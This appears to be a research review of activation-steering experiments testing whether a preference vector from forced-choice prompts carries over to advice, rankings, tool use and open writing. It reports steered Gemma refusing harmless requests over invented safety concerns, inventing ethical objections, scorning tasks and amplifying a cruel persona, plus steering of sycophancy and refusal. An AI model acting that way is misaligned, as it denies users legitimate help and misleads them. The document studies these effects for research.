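When models could give neutral answers for stated preferences, they did so between 48% and 100% of the time. The higher correlation in the middle row suggests that the remaining answers reflected firmer priorities, and that forced choice had mixed these with near-arbitrary picks. Among the sixteen models with a published capability score, the middle row was also the only condition in which more capable models had significantly higher correlations (0.58, against −0.2 with forced choice throughout).

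The collapse in the bottom row is harder to interpret because some models answered "equal" or "depends" to nearly every dilemma. A ranking built from the few remaining choices will be noisy whatever the model's preferences are, and Mahajan and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation becomes unreliable here. The result does show that models made many of their choices in the dilemmas only because the format required them to, but not that they act against their stated values once they are free not to choose.

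*Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) more directly compared multiple-choice and free-flowing answers to questions that the available information about preferences does not settle. For each of four models, the format made a significant difference in about half of the 20 conditions, from 8 for OSS-120B to 11 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The size of the effect depended heavily on the task.

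The evidence does not show that forced choice simply creates preferences. GPT-4o's ranking of countries came from comparisons presented in both orders, so a habit of picking one position is unlikely to explain it, and some difference between the countries must have affected the answers. Training could also explain the model's neutral answers. A model that has learned to call all lives equal might still treat them unequally when drafting triage guidance, where nobody offers it a "no preference" option.

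But the difference could also be a weak signal that matters only when the model must choose one option. The preference vector could work the same way for tasks that Gemma has about equal preferences for. Steering would then decide nearly every forced choice between the story and the proof, while Gemma's free-form answers would still describe either as a good way to spend the evening.

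## How to test whether the effect carries over to other formats

To test whether steering works outside forced choice, we can give a model the same decision in several formats, steer it the same way in each, and compare how far its choices move. The design below and the transfer ratio that scores it combine methods that researchers have used separately, but neither comes from a published study.

### One decision in four formats

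The experimenter writes one paragraph describing the story and one describing the proof, and puts the same two paragraphs into four prompts.

| Format | What the model receives | What the experimenter records |
|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | Both descriptions, labelled A and B, with an instruction to complete one | Which task it starts |
| Open recommendation | A message from a user with one free evening that contains both descriptions and asks for thoughts | Which task the reply recommends, if either |
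| Ranked list | Both descriptions and two others, with a request to rank all four | The position of each task |
| Tool-using task | A folder with each description in its own file, and enough steps to finish only one task | Which task the agent works on |

The direction, layer, steering strength and wording of the options must stay the same in every format. Wording matters because the experimenter steers the tokens that describe each option. A full task description in a forced-choice prompt might be a hundred tokens long, while a user asking for advice might mention only "a half-finished story". The total steering would then be much larger in forced choice, and a weaker effect on advice could be due to the shorter wording rather than the format.

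The number of steered options also has to match across formats, since Gilg and colleagues got about twice the swing from steering both tasks as from steering one. A test that steers one item in a ranked list therefore needs a forced-choice version that steers only one. The test should sometimes steer the item down instead of up, since Gemma's preference for most benign tasks seems to have little room to increase.

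Putting each task description in a separate file keeps the tool-using test from becoming another forced choice, as it would with a numbered list. The agent reads the descriptions at different times and shows its decision by what it does next.

### Why the push must favour one option

Predicted choices depend only on differences between utilities, so a value signal can change which option the model selects only if it raises one option's utility relative to the others. Steering every token raises the utility of the story, the proof and everything else in the prompt. If the direction is a pure value signal, the model should assign both tasks higher utility and still recommend the same one. It could also become more willing to do either task, because refusing is an option too, and the prompt contains no description of refusal to steer, so steering raises both tasks relative to refusing. Steering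 every token is therefore a poor test of selection, since a general decision variable and a broad change in willingness both predict that the model will become more willing but recommend the same task.

Experiments on tool use show the difference between changing whether a model calls a tool and changing which tool it calls. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (2026) describes a direction for calling tools in general. Pushing against it made calls less likely for all six tools left out of the data used to find it, but this gives no reason to expect a change in which tool the agent prefers. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses differences between the vectors for individual tools to change which one a model calls. One version subtracts the average of all fifteen tool vectors from the vector for the desired tool. This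 removes what the tools have in common, and it still switched 68–80% as many calls as a direction that takes the model's original tool into account.

Equal increases in the utility of two options cancel only if the model's choices depend on the difference between them, which may not be the case. *Generalized Multivariate Extreme Value Models for Explicit Route Choice Sets* (2018), a paper on traffic modelling, compares two routes that cost 1 and 6 with two that cost 100 and 105. A model based on differences predicts the same choices in both cases, but real travellers would probably care much less about the difference in the second. Something similar could happen in a language model if one task's utility is already near its maximum. Steering both tasks upward would then narrow the gap, and the model would choose the lower-utility task more often even though the steering didn't favour it. Steering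 only one option, and swapping which one across trials, avoids this problem.

### Finding the right tokens

In a list, the experimenter locates each item's description and adds the vector only to the tokens within it. Labels and line breaks are left unsteered because the line break after an option can carry a signal that marks that option as the answer. Models process tokens from left to right, so steering one item can affect how they process later items but not earlier ones. Rotating the order of the items balances this effect across them.

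The same method works in a long document. Gilg and colleagues used prompts in which a routine business request hid an ethical problem. Steering the passage about the problem changed how often Gemma raised it, while steering a neutral passage of similar length did not. A transfer test needs the same comparison. If steering a paragraph about the weather moved the advice towards the story as much as steering the story itself did, the effect could not come from the model valuing the story more.

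A tool result arrives partway through a run, so the software has to find the description in the returned text and steer the model as it processes those tokens. Models usually store and reuse their computations on earlier text, so the steering can still affect later steps. If the software discards the stored values and reprocesses the history, it has to steer the same tokens again, or later steps will run unsteered without warning. The agent may also copy the description into its own notes. It seems cleaner to leave those copies unsteered in every format, so that any lasting effect comes from the original steering.

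The hardest case is when a user writes only, "I have a free evening. Any ideas?" The prompt contains no tokens about the story, so there are none to steer until the model writes them, and by then it has already chosen to mention the story. Steering then could affect whether the model goes on to endorse the idea, but not whether it mentions it.

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can steer them at that stage. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) compares steering a small model with an emotion vector during its reasoning alone and during the whole response. The two had broadly similar effects in several tasks involving risky choices. This shows that the reasoning stage matters, but the steering covered all of the reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show whether steering can favour one idea within it. A workable compromise is to let the model brainstorm without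 steering, then put its ideas into a new message and apply steering to only one of them. This makes the test less open-ended than the original question, because the options are in the prompt again.

### The transfer ratio

Suppose the unsteered model picks the story in 50% of forced choices, and steering raises this to 84%. The inverse of Φ converts these rates to 0 and about 1.0, so the shift is 1.0 in utility units. In free recommendations, the same steering raises the story's share from 50% to 60%, which is a shift of about 0.25. The transfer ratio is then

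transfer ratio = shift in the new format / shift in forced choice = 0.25 / 1.0 = 0.25

The recommendation rate counts only replies that favour one of the two tasks. The experimenter reports other replies, such as "go to bed early", separately, because a drop in them shows that the model is more willing to suggest work, not that it prefers the story.

Percentages alone would be misleading because the same shift changes a rate by different amounts depending on where it starts. A shift of 1.0 adds 34 points to a rate of 50%, but fewer than 5 points to a rate of 95%. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this pattern when they steered Llama-3.1-8B towards personas such as a narcissist and asked it yes-or-no questions. The rate of in-character answers followed an S-shaped curve as steering strength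 increased, while the log-odds rose roughly in proportion to that strength. Log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio between the chance of an in-character answer and the chance of the other answer. Using log-odds instead of the Thurstonian scale would change the example's ratio only from 0.25 to 0.24.

Yes-or-no questions are close to forced choice, so the pattern might not hold for advice. But *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar linear range at small steering strengths in open-ended generation. It compares the probabilities a model assigns to two prewritten answers, one expressing the target concept and the other its opposite. An experimenter could do the same with a reply recommending the story and a reply recommending the proof. This would be more precise than sampling replies, but it would miss any recommendations the experimenter had not thought of.

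If the rate rises from 50% to 60% with 200 sampled replies per condition, the 95% confidence interval for the shift runs from about 0 to 0.5. Narrowing the interval to ±0.1 would take about 1,200 replies per condition, and more if the replies came from only a few pairs of tasks.

A ratio of 0.25 is ambiguous even when measured precisely, because utility is measured in units of the noise in the choices. If advice is four times as noisy as forced choice, perhaps because more considerations affect it, the same change in value would produce only a quarter of the shift. The experimenter can check this with unsteered pairs whose fitted utilities differ by 1.0. If the model recommends the higher-utility task 60% of the time, steering affects its advice as much as a natural difference of the same size, and the effect has carried over fully. If it recommends that task 84% of the time, most of the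 steering effect has been lost.

In a ranked list, a task's expected rank is one plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival task ranks above it. Suppose the story has a utility of 0 and its rivals have utilities of 0.5, 0 and −0.5. The rivals rank above it with probabilities 0.69, 0.50 and 0.31, so its expected rank is 2.5. Adding 1.0 to its utility lowers these probabilities to 0.31, 0.16 and 0.07, which gives an expected rank of about 1.5. Adding 0.25 would give about 2.2.

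The other three tasks provide a further check. *Revisiting consistency with random utility maximisation* (Hess, Daly and Batley, 2018) explains that random utility models require the difference in utility between two options not to depend on a third. Raising the story's utility should therefore leave the order of the other three tasks unchanged, apart from ordinary noise. If their order changes much more than usual, the intervention has probably disturbed the whole ranking. A small change would not rule out a utility direction, because the paper also reviews models of human choice that drop this requirement.

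### Controls

Random directions of the same size show how much of an effect comes from just disturbing the option's tokens. The experimenter needs several, because one might happen to overlap with something the model uses. Some should also match the ways real activations vary, because a direction drawn uniformly from thousands of dimensions may lie mostly where activations hardly vary, and could have unusually little effect on the model.

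To avoid mistaking a nicer tone for a preference, the experimenter could steer with a sentiment direction, fitted by contrasting favourable and unfavourable descriptions of the same things. If this shifts recommendations as much as steering with the utility direction does, the effect is not specific to utility. But liking something probably involves positive sentiment, so some overlap is to be expected even if the utility direction does represent value. A more informative test would be to subtract the sentiment component from the utility direction and steer with what remains.

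An experimenter can use an answer-label direction to test whether steering might only mark an option as the answer. The direction is fitted on factual multiple-choice questions, where liking should play little part, by separating the option the model will pick from the others. Steering with this direction should affect forced choices but not advice. If it affects both, a similar result from the utility direction would be poor evidence of valuation. This concern is realistic, since *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) cites earlier research in which spurious biases accounted for much of steering's effect on individual inputs, and steering towards some concepts moved the model away from them.

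A coherence check excludes choices from responses that steering has made incoherent. Each format needs its own check, because a steering strength that keeps responses coherent in one format may not do so in another. When Gilg and colleagues steered task descriptions at a strength of 0.10, about 90% of Gemma's forced-choice responses remained coherent. When they steered every token during open-ended writing at the same strength, but at a slightly later layer, 97% of responses were incoherent. The experimenter should also report how many responses failed the check, in case steering makes more of the responses that favour one task incoherent.

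Coherence is harder to judge in tool-using tasks. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) uses the share of scenarios without any tool calls as a sign of breakdown. For one trait, steering only while the model processed the prompt redirected behaviour at a strength of 2, but at a strength of 3 the model made no tool calls in 84% of scenarios. The unsteered model made no tool calls in 38%, so this measure may also count scenarios where the model is coherent but doesn't act. Reading a sample of transcripts would help separate the two.

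Blind judging keeps the expectations of the person or model scoring the replies from biasing the scores. The judge sees only the reply and the two descriptions, not the steering condition, and answers "story", "proof" or "neither". The judge's accuracy also matters, because advice needs much more interpretation than a forced choice. If a judge got 10% of replies backwards, a true rate of 84% would be measured as 77%, and the transfer ratio would fall from 1 to 0.75 even if the effect had carried over fully.

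A steering effect is easier to detect when the model's baseline choice rate is not close to 0% or 100%. In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025), forced-choice answers changed in sudden steps as the steering strength passed certain thresholds. When the prompt described an extroverted character, the answers stayed in character at every strength tested. A user's mention that the proof is due tomorrow could hide a steering effect in the same way. The best pairs to test are options that the model chooses at fairly similar rates in every format.

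The experimenter can also run the test in reverse, by fitting a direction to free-form recommendations and using it to steer forced choices. Without this check, a failure caused by a poorly fitted original direction could be mistaken for evidence that the formats share no signal. The two directions need not point the same way. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) built vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. This suggests comparing the directions by their effects rather than the angle between them. However, all 36 datasets used binary choices, so the result does not show that a forced-choice vector will work in free text.

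### Why a null result can mislead

If steering doesn't change what an agent does, the cause may be the task. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) examines whether stored memories bias tool calls. As a check, it also gives each model explicit instructions to favour one kind of setting, such as the fastest, or its opposite. If even these instructions don't change the tool call, finding no effect from memories is uninformative. A transfer test could similarly tell the agent that it loves fiction and finds proofs tedious. The tasks must also be clearly different, because the tool vectors that could redirect calls among fifteen tools failed when two tools were near-synonyms.

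The best layer for steering forced choices may not be the best for steering advice, and Bigelow and colleagues found that steering typically worked in only one layer or a few. After running the test with matched settings, the experimenter should therefore search for the best layer in each format, using the direction fitted at that layer. The experimenter should choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and measure the effect on another, as Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) did in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. Otherwise, a search over many layers would eventually produce an effect by chance.

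Token position raises a similar problem. In forced choice, the model may evaluate a task while reading its description, but when giving advice it may do so at the end of the message or while planning a sentence. Steering at the description's tokens would then come too early, or the model might overwrite the change before using it. The experimenter can try steering at later tokens, but these often contain information about both tasks, which makes it harder to favour one.

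Removing the direction is a useful second test, but it can give a different result from steering when the model has several routes to the same behaviour. This may be the case for Gemma, whose forced choices barely changed after removal. Therefore, if removing the direction has no effect on free-form advice, that would not show that the formats use different signals.

Wang and colleagues found that the number of directions involved can depend on context, even when the behaviour looks the same. In two small models, a single direction could both produce refusals and suppress the refusal of harmful requests. But when an instruction told the models to refuse everything, even five directions did not give reliable control. Similarly, one direction might be enough to control what a model picks, while many are needed to control what it recommends. If so, the direction could still play a part in advice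 even if the transfer ratio were low.

### What the possible results would support

| Result | Account it supports |
|---|---|
| Steering one option shifts recommendations, rankings and tool use towards it, about as far as a natural difference in utility would; the control directions do not | General decision variable |
| Steering shifts only forced choices, even after a search over layers and tokens, while explicit instructions shift every format | Format-specific answering circuit |
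| Steering shifts recommendations and rankings but not the agent's work, while explicit instructions shift all three | Value signal that the model reads only for selecting |
| Steering one option makes the model warmer about it without changing which one it recommends | Broad change of tone or willingness |
| The sentiment direction shifts every format as much as the utility direction does | Either a general decision variable or a change of tone confined to one option |
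| A direction fitted to recommendations shifts every format, but the original direction shifts only forced choices | General decision variable that the original direction captures poorly |

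## What happens when the direction is steered during open-ended writing

The most direct evidence comes from Gilg and colleagues, who steered Gemma-3-27B along the preference vector while it answered prompts that didn't involve a choice between two tasks. Steering changed how willing Gemma sounded, how strongly it played a character, and whether it objected to something in a document. These results are for Gemma only, and steering had little effect on Qwen even in forced choice.

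### Attitude towards a request

Some prompts were as simple as "tell me about yourself" or a request to complete a task. At c = −0.05, Gemma refused harmless requests, citing made-up safety concerns. Without steering, it cooperated. At c = +0.05, it asserted its own preferences and turned down work as beneath it. On a scale from 1 to 10, it rated its willingness 0 under negative steering and 12 under positive steering, both outside the scale.

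Gilg and colleagues give qualitative examples for three prompts, each with negative, zero and positive steering. These examples show the effects steering can have, but not how often they occur.

When Gilg and colleagues steered every token at layer 25, a judge model (Gemini 3 Flash) found at most 4% of open-ended replies incoherent at strengths up to 0.05, and 11% at +0.07. The replies at 0.05 were therefore mostly readable, even though answers of 0 and 12 might suggest that the push had broken the model. However, a fluent refusal based on an imaginary danger could pass a coherence check even if steering had disrupted the model.

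Steering affected tone even though these prompts contain no list of options, so the strictest version of the format-specific account, in which only a circuit for answering two-option prompts can use the vector, seems wrong. A weaker version is still possible, in which the same direction affects forced choices through an answering circuit and affects tone through some other mechanism.

The positive examples are harder to explain than the negative ones. If the vector represented how much Gemma likes the task in front of it, adding the vector should make Gemma keen to start. Gemma rating its willingness at 12 out of 10 fits this prediction, but Gemma dismissing work as beneath it does not. Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector encodes a positive or negative stance with no fixed content. The disdain may arise because steering every token also raises Gemma's opinion of itself, sometimes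 more than its opinion of the task. Such steering favours no option over another, so these examples cannot show whether Gemma would recommend a different task.

### Playing a character more strongly

Gilg and colleagues also steered Gemma at layer 25 while it played different characters. When it played Damien Kross, the cruel character from the probe tests, steering raised the judged evilness of its open-ended replies from 3.14 to 4.9. Steering also made a contrarian character more contrarian. For the default assistant, which has no persona prompt, evilness stayed at 1.02, near the bottom of the scale.

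Gilg and colleagues interpret the vector as amplifying whatever the active persona favours, which is cruelty for Damien Kross and presumably helpfulness for the default assistant. If the vector represented evil itself, it should have made the assistant more evil too, which it did not.

Probe readings taken without steering offer some support. The assistant's utilities correlate with the evil persona's at −0.15, so the predictions of a probe that recorded only what the assistant likes should also correlate slightly negatively with the evil persona's utilities. When Gilg and colleagues applied the assistant's probe to activations recorded under the evil prompt, its predictions correlated with that persona's utilities at 0.24, a weak correlation that accounts for about 6% of the variation. The project's earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a correlation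 of −0.16 for the same persona with a different version of the probe.

Research on emotions also makes it plausible that a model uses the same internal machinery for different characters. *Do bots feel bad?* (Williams, 2026), a philosophical review, reports that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found directions for emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had one set for the current speaker's emotions and another for the other speaker's, and it used both sets whether the speakers were the assistant, a user or fictional characters. If Gemma handles evaluations similarly, steering would strengthen the attitudes of whichever character it is writing.

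Another explanation is that the vector makes Gemma follow its prompt more closely. The persona prompt tells Gemma to be cruel, and a score of 3.14 leaves room for more cruelty, so a more obedient Gemma would score higher. The default assistant has no instruction to be evil, so its score would stay at the minimum. This explanation therefore predicts the evilness scores as well as persona amplification does.

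Steering the default assistant gives some evidence against the compliance explanation. Gilg and colleagues found at least one case in which positive steering made Gemma refuse an ordinary task as beneath it, which greater compliance cannot explain. Negative steering also did not always produce a refusal. But this evidence rests on a few examples and concerns compliance with the user. Gemma could follow a persona prompt more closely while deferring less to the user.

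Pairwise steering doesn't settle the matter either. Each task in a two-option prompt is a request, so a push towards compliance on one task's tokens would make Gemma do that task, which is the observed result.

Gemma's portrayal of Damien Kross may also normally be muted because its training discourages cruel text, and steering may weaken that effect. This explanation seems plausible because steering along the vector affects refusals more generally. It would mean that the vector removes a restraint on the persona without necessarily strengthening the persona's values.

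Steering a model that learned a character through training, without a persona prompt, could test the compliance reading. If steering still strengthened the character, obedience to a persona prompt could not be the cause. So far, researchers have mainly used probes to predict such models' utilities, with mixed results. Gilg and colleagues examined eleven versions of Llama-3.1-8B that other researchers had trained to have characters such as sarcastic or poetic. A probe fitted on the ordinary model predicted each version's utilities better than the ordinary model's own utilities did. But for a version of Qwen trained to be sadistic, the ordinary model's probe gave predictions that correlated at only −0.10 with the new utilities.

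A lazy character would test whether steering makes the model more compliant with the user. The personas that Gilg and colleagues used for pairwise choices include a slacker who hates effort. When asked for a long essay, this character should write less if steering amplifies the persona, and more if steering increases compliance.

### One passage in a long document

In the experiment that comes closest to testing a free-form decision, Gilg and colleagues hid ethical problems in routine business requests. In one of the nine scenarios, a chief financial officer is drafting an email that tips off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. Each scenario has a harmless version, identical except that a routine passage replaces the problem. The researchers steered only the tokens of that passage, and only while Gemma was processing the prompt. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then graded how far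 each reply disclosed an ethical concern, on a five-level scale.

Steering the passage about the real problem could suppress a warning that Gemma would otherwise have given. Gemma never flagged the harmless twins without steering, but a push of −0.05 on the routine passage made it invent ethical concerns in 22 of 45 replies (49%), with five replies for each of nine scenarios. When Gilg and colleagues applied the same push to a neutral passage of similar length elsewhere in the prompt, Gemma did so in 1 of 45 replies (2%).

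This is a better test than the examples of attitude for three reasons. The prompt doesn't list "raise a concern" as an option, so any concern Gemma raises is its own addition. The steering is applied to only one passage, so it can change how Gemma treats that passage relative to everything else. It also ends before Gemma starts to write, so it can't directly change the tone of each word in the reply. Any effect on the reply has to carry over from how Gemma processed the passage.

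The difference between 49% and 2% is too large to be noise in 45 independent replies, but replies to the same scenario are probably not independent. In the extreme case, Gemma would either always or never raise a concern about a given scenario, and the result would come from four or five of the nine scenarios. The effect would still be real, but we could not be confident that it extends to other kinds of document.

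The small effect of steering the neutral passage is also puzzling. Both passages are harmless, so if steering simply made any content seem bad, steering either one should have produced objections. Perhaps the passage in the first location describes conduct that could conceivably be wrong, whereas the neutral one contains nothing to object to. The measure may also explain part of the difference, because Gilg and colleagues report a "disclosure-specific" rate, which would miss complaints about the neutral passage if it counts only concerns about the issue built into the scenario. Reading the replies would show which explanation is right.

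The comparison between passages shows that the effect depends on where the vector is applied, but it doesn't show that the effect is specific to the preference vector. A direction for ordinary negative sentiment might have the same effect on the same passage. Subtracting the vector may also make a passage resemble harmful content, since harmful requests have the lowest utilities. Gemma's output would then reflect apparent harm in the passage rather than a broader dislike. Gilg and colleagues would probably reply, fairly, that representing something as harmful is one way of representing it as bad. But a judgement that something is unethical may have little influence on which of two harmless tasks a model recommends.

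Going from 2% to 49% is a shift of about 2 units on the Thurstonian scale, compared with about 4.7 for the full swing in forced choice. The effect on Gemma's warnings is therefore substantial, but dividing one figure by the other would not give a transfer ratio, because the two experiments involve different decisions.

### Ratings and an earlier null result

The project's earlier report, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found that steering had no strong measurable effect on Gemma's answers to open questions such as "how do you feel?". A judge model compared a small sample of steered replies with normal ones. A sample that small could easily miss a moderate effect, but it should have revealed changes as dramatic as those in the later examples if they were common.

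There is more data on ratings, for which Gemma rated 200 tasks individually, with ten samples and three response formats. Steering the tokens of the task description had no noticeable effect. With steering on the marker that opens Gemma's turn, ratings in two of the three formats rose fairly steadily with steering strength, from mostly "bad" to between "neutral" and "good". Steering while Gemma wrote its answer gave nearly the same results.

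Steering the description tokens had no detectable effect on ratings, although steering the same kind of tokens along the same direction did shift forced choices. The effect may not carry over from choices to ratings, but the two tests were also not matched. The choice experiment steered both tasks, whereas a rating prompt contains only one. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* notes that steering one task in a pair had an even weaker effect on choices, and a coarse rating scale could hide a shift that small.

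The choice of layer may also explain the null result. Steering the description at layer 31 is probably too late, as it seems to have been in the early choice experiment, but steering the marker at the start of the reply at that layer could still affect the answer. If this is right, Gemma may process its evaluations in similar stages for ratings and for choices, and steering the description at layer 23 should change the ratings too. That experiment would take little compute, and a null result at layer 23 would be much stronger evidence against transfer than the one at layer 31.

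Even then, ratings would not be enough to answer the main question, because steering at the start of the reply might only make words like "good" more likely. If ratings rose equally for all 200 tasks, the order of the tasks would stay the same.

We also shouldn't expect ratings to follow choices perfectly, because they differ even without steering. Williams describes a study in which Ren and colleagues had models rate how happy conversations made them, from 1 to 7, and also compare the conversations in pairs. The two measures correlated at 0.47 on average across 42 models. This evidence is behavioural, so it doesn't show whether the disagreement comes from different internal signals or from different uses of the same one.

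### A valence vector that affects writing and later choices

The closest follow-up from late 2026 is *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence* (Berg and Kaiser, 2026). Berg and Kaiser note that a model may answer direct questions about its feelings with a script it learned in training, so they studied its choices. They made a valence vector by contrasting short first-person passages about pleasant states, such as contentment, with passages about unpleasant ones, such as dread, rather than from forced choices like the preference vector.

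Berg and Kaiser then told a model that it was in one of two "zones" with meaningless names, such as K7 and M2, and asked it to write a few sentences about its experience there. The model visited each zone six times, and they steered it only during visits to one of them. Finally, they switched off the steering and asked the model to choose a zone to continue in.

More positive steering made the passages about that zone more positive and the model more likely to choose it. Part of this effect came through the words, because the text still shifted the choice when the model reprocessed it without steering. Another part came through the computations the model stores as it reads. To isolate these, Berg and Kaiser kept the visible text the same and steered the model only while it processed the passages about one zone. This steering alone changed the later choice in five of the seven models they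 tested.

Steering during open-ended writing can affect a decision made after the steering has stopped, which complicates multi-turn tests of advice. If a steered model describes the proof with disdain, that description stays in the conversation and could lead the model to advise against the proof later. Any text with the same tone might have this effect, so the result would not show that the advice depends on the vector itself.

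Gemma-3-27B was one of the two models without a robust effect from stored computations. Berg and Kaiser steered every model at its middle layer, which in Gemma is layer 31. That may again be too late, so the lack of a robust effect is not clear evidence against the idea that a value signal guides Gemma's choices. The experiment is worth repeating on Gemma at layer 23, with both the valence vector and the preference vector.

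Another finding suggests that a direction can change the tone of a model's writing before training has given the model's stored computations much influence over its choices. Berg and Kaiser set the steering strength for every model high enough to change the tone of its writing. Yet in the base version of OLMo-2-32B, an open-weight model, the stored computations had almost no effect on the choice between zones. The effect was still small after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. It emerged mainly during direct preference optimisation, a later stage in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

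The effect was about the same size when the passages described another person's visit. Berg and Kaiser infer that the model treats the induced state as a property of the zone, available to anyone who is choosing, rather than as a record of how the model itself felt there. This fits the results for tasks and passages in Gemma, where steering seems to make a particular task or passage look better or worse. It also fits Williams's argument that current experiments do not adequately separate states that play the role of pleasure or displeasure from preferences, value judgements or role-play.

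### From attitude to recommendation

The evidence from Gemma strongly suggests that the preference vector matters even when a prompt doesn't demand A or B. When Gemma writes free text, steering can change its stance towards a request and its judgement of a particular passage. But no experiment with this vector gave Gemma several options and recorded which one it recommended in its own words.

Attitudes and recommendations can change separately. Suppose the user with the free evening describes the story and the proof, and a negative push is applied to the description of the proof. Gemma might warn that checking a colleague's unpublished proof raises a confidentiality issue but still recommend it if the colleague agrees. The effect would then look large in a count of warnings but be absent from a count of recommendations. A push too weak to produce any warning might also tip a close decision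 towards the story.

*Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* found that steering along personality-trait directions reliably changed forced-choice answers but had limited influence on open-ended writing. Personality traits are not utilities, so this result doesn't predict how the preference vector would behave.

The document experiment would need only a small change to measure recommendations. Each prompt could describe two suppliers in separate passages and ask for advice on a contract. The researchers could steer one supplier's passage or a neutral passage of the same length. A judge would record which supplier Gemma recommended, whether or not the reply raised any concerns.

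## Whether other vectors taken from two-option prompts work in free text

Researchers have also built steering vectors from two-option prompts for behaviours such as flattery and refusal, and some have tested them on open-ended questions. Their results give a rough idea of how often such vectors still work in free text, and of what goes wrong when they don't. Most of these results come from open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the rate could be different in larger ones.

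### Vectors built from answer letters

The best-known method is contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, applied to an early family of open models from Meta. They started with questions that had two possible answers, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. For example, one question asked whether the model consented to a change that would make it use more slang, and answering yes counted as corrigibility, or willingness to accept correction. They ran each question through the model twice, once ending in "A" and once in "B", and recorded the activations at that letter. The steering vector is the average difference:

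v = (1/N) Σ [a(q_i, matching letter) − a(q_i, other letter)]

where a gives the activations, q_i is the i-th of N questions, and the matching letter is the one that shows the behaviour.

The two prompts in a pair are identical except for the last letter, so their topic and wording cancel out. The difference between the letters cancels only if A and B are the matching answer equally often. Even then, the vector comes from a position where a letter stands for a listed answer, so it could represent the behaviour itself or just the fact that the chosen item shows it. The latter would mean little in a prompt without a list. The preference vector avoids this problem because its activations come from single-task prompts.

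To test free text, Panickssery and colleagues removed the answer options from held-out questions and wrote new questions for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They added the vector at every token after the prompt, and GPT-4 scored how strongly each answer showed the behaviour, on a scale up to 10. In Llama 2 7B, scores for five of the seven behaviours rose from negative steering to no steering to positive steering. Preference for immediate rewards changed the most, from 0.20 to 1.65 to 4.38. Refusal stayed at about 4.6 in all three conditions. Willingness to coordinate with other AI systems rose with steering in either direction, from 0.26 without steering to 0.58 in one direction and 0.94 in the other.

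Panickssery and colleagues conclude that the vectors generalise to free text, while *Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) describes the same experiment as showing limited transfer. Both descriptions are fair, because most behaviours moved in the intended direction but some effects were small, and positive steering raised sycophancy only to 1.26 out of 10.

In this case, steering transferred to free text better than fine-tuning did. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned the model to choose the sycophantic letter, its sycophancy score in free text fell from 0.58 to 0. A model can therefore learn to pick certain answers from a list without behaving that way elsewhere, even when a vector taken from the same questions affects both its choices and its free text.

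In *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, Im and Li (2025) compared four ways of computing a steering vector in Llama 2 7B. For free text, they built new vectors from pairs that ended in the text of an answer instead of a letter. Their experiment therefore tests whether each method works in both formats, but not whether a single vector does, which is harder to achieve.

Even so, the size of an effect in multiple choice poorly predicted its size in free text. With the averaging method, the probability of the refusing answer ranged from 23% under negative steering to 88% under positive steering, the largest swing of the seven behaviours. In free text, GPT-4's ratings for the two directions of steering differed by only 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. "One-boxing", a choice in a decision-theory puzzle, had the smallest multiple-choice swing, from 32% to 65%, but the largest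 free-text difference, 2.66 points. Im and Li tuned the steering strength for multiple choice but fixed it for free text, which could explain part of the mismatch.

The best method also depended on the format. In multiple choice, the average-difference vector beat one taken from a trained classifier on all seven behaviours. In free text, the classifier's vector did better on three, and by a wide margin for corrigibility (7.58 points against 2.28). The preference vector comes from a fitted probe, which is closer to the classifier's vector than to an average difference, so it could transfer better or worse than the results for contrastive activation addition suggest.

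### A stricter test on four models

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested transfer more carefully. Raj built vectors by contrastive activation addition for Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, and used two-option questions to pick the best layer for each behaviour. Raj chose the steering strength with the largest effect that kept estimated losses on three standard benchmarks within 3 percentage points. Raj fixed these settings before testing free text, so the free-text results could not influence them.

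The free-text test used 24 prompts for each of three behaviours. GPT-5.6 Sol scored the answers from 0 to 4 without being told which model had written them or how Raj had steered it. The table compares the average scores with the earlier ones for Llama 2. Each cell gives the scores under negative steering, no steering and positive steering.

| Behaviour | Llama 2 7B in 2023, scored up to 10 | Four models in 2026, scored up to 4 |
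|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 0.26, 0.58, 1.26 | 1.35, 2.29, 2.77 |
| Refusal | 4.60, 4.62, 4.62 | 2.25, 2.62, 2.51 |
| Hallucination | 2.60, 3.28, 3.84 | 2.08, 1.86, 2.08 |

Sycophancy steering worked in free text in both experiments. In Raj's experiment, negative steering made the models refuse less, but positive steering did not make them refuse more. Hallucination increased slightly under both negative and positive steering.

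Scores rose in order across the three conditions for five of seven behaviours in the 2023 experiment and one of three in Raj's. If we count that pattern as an effect carrying over, it did so in six of ten cases, although three behaviours appear twice and the count ignores effect sizes. A vector from two-option prompts therefore seems somewhat more likely than not to push free text in the intended direction, but we can't assume it will for any particular behaviour.

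Nobody checked Raj's judge against human raters. Raj also excluded prompts where Llama 3.1 hadn't finished its answer after 4,096 tokens, which removed 7 of its 24 refusal prompts under negative steering and 5 of its 24 hallucination prompts under positive steering. The averages therefore leave out some of the cases where steering disrupted the model most.

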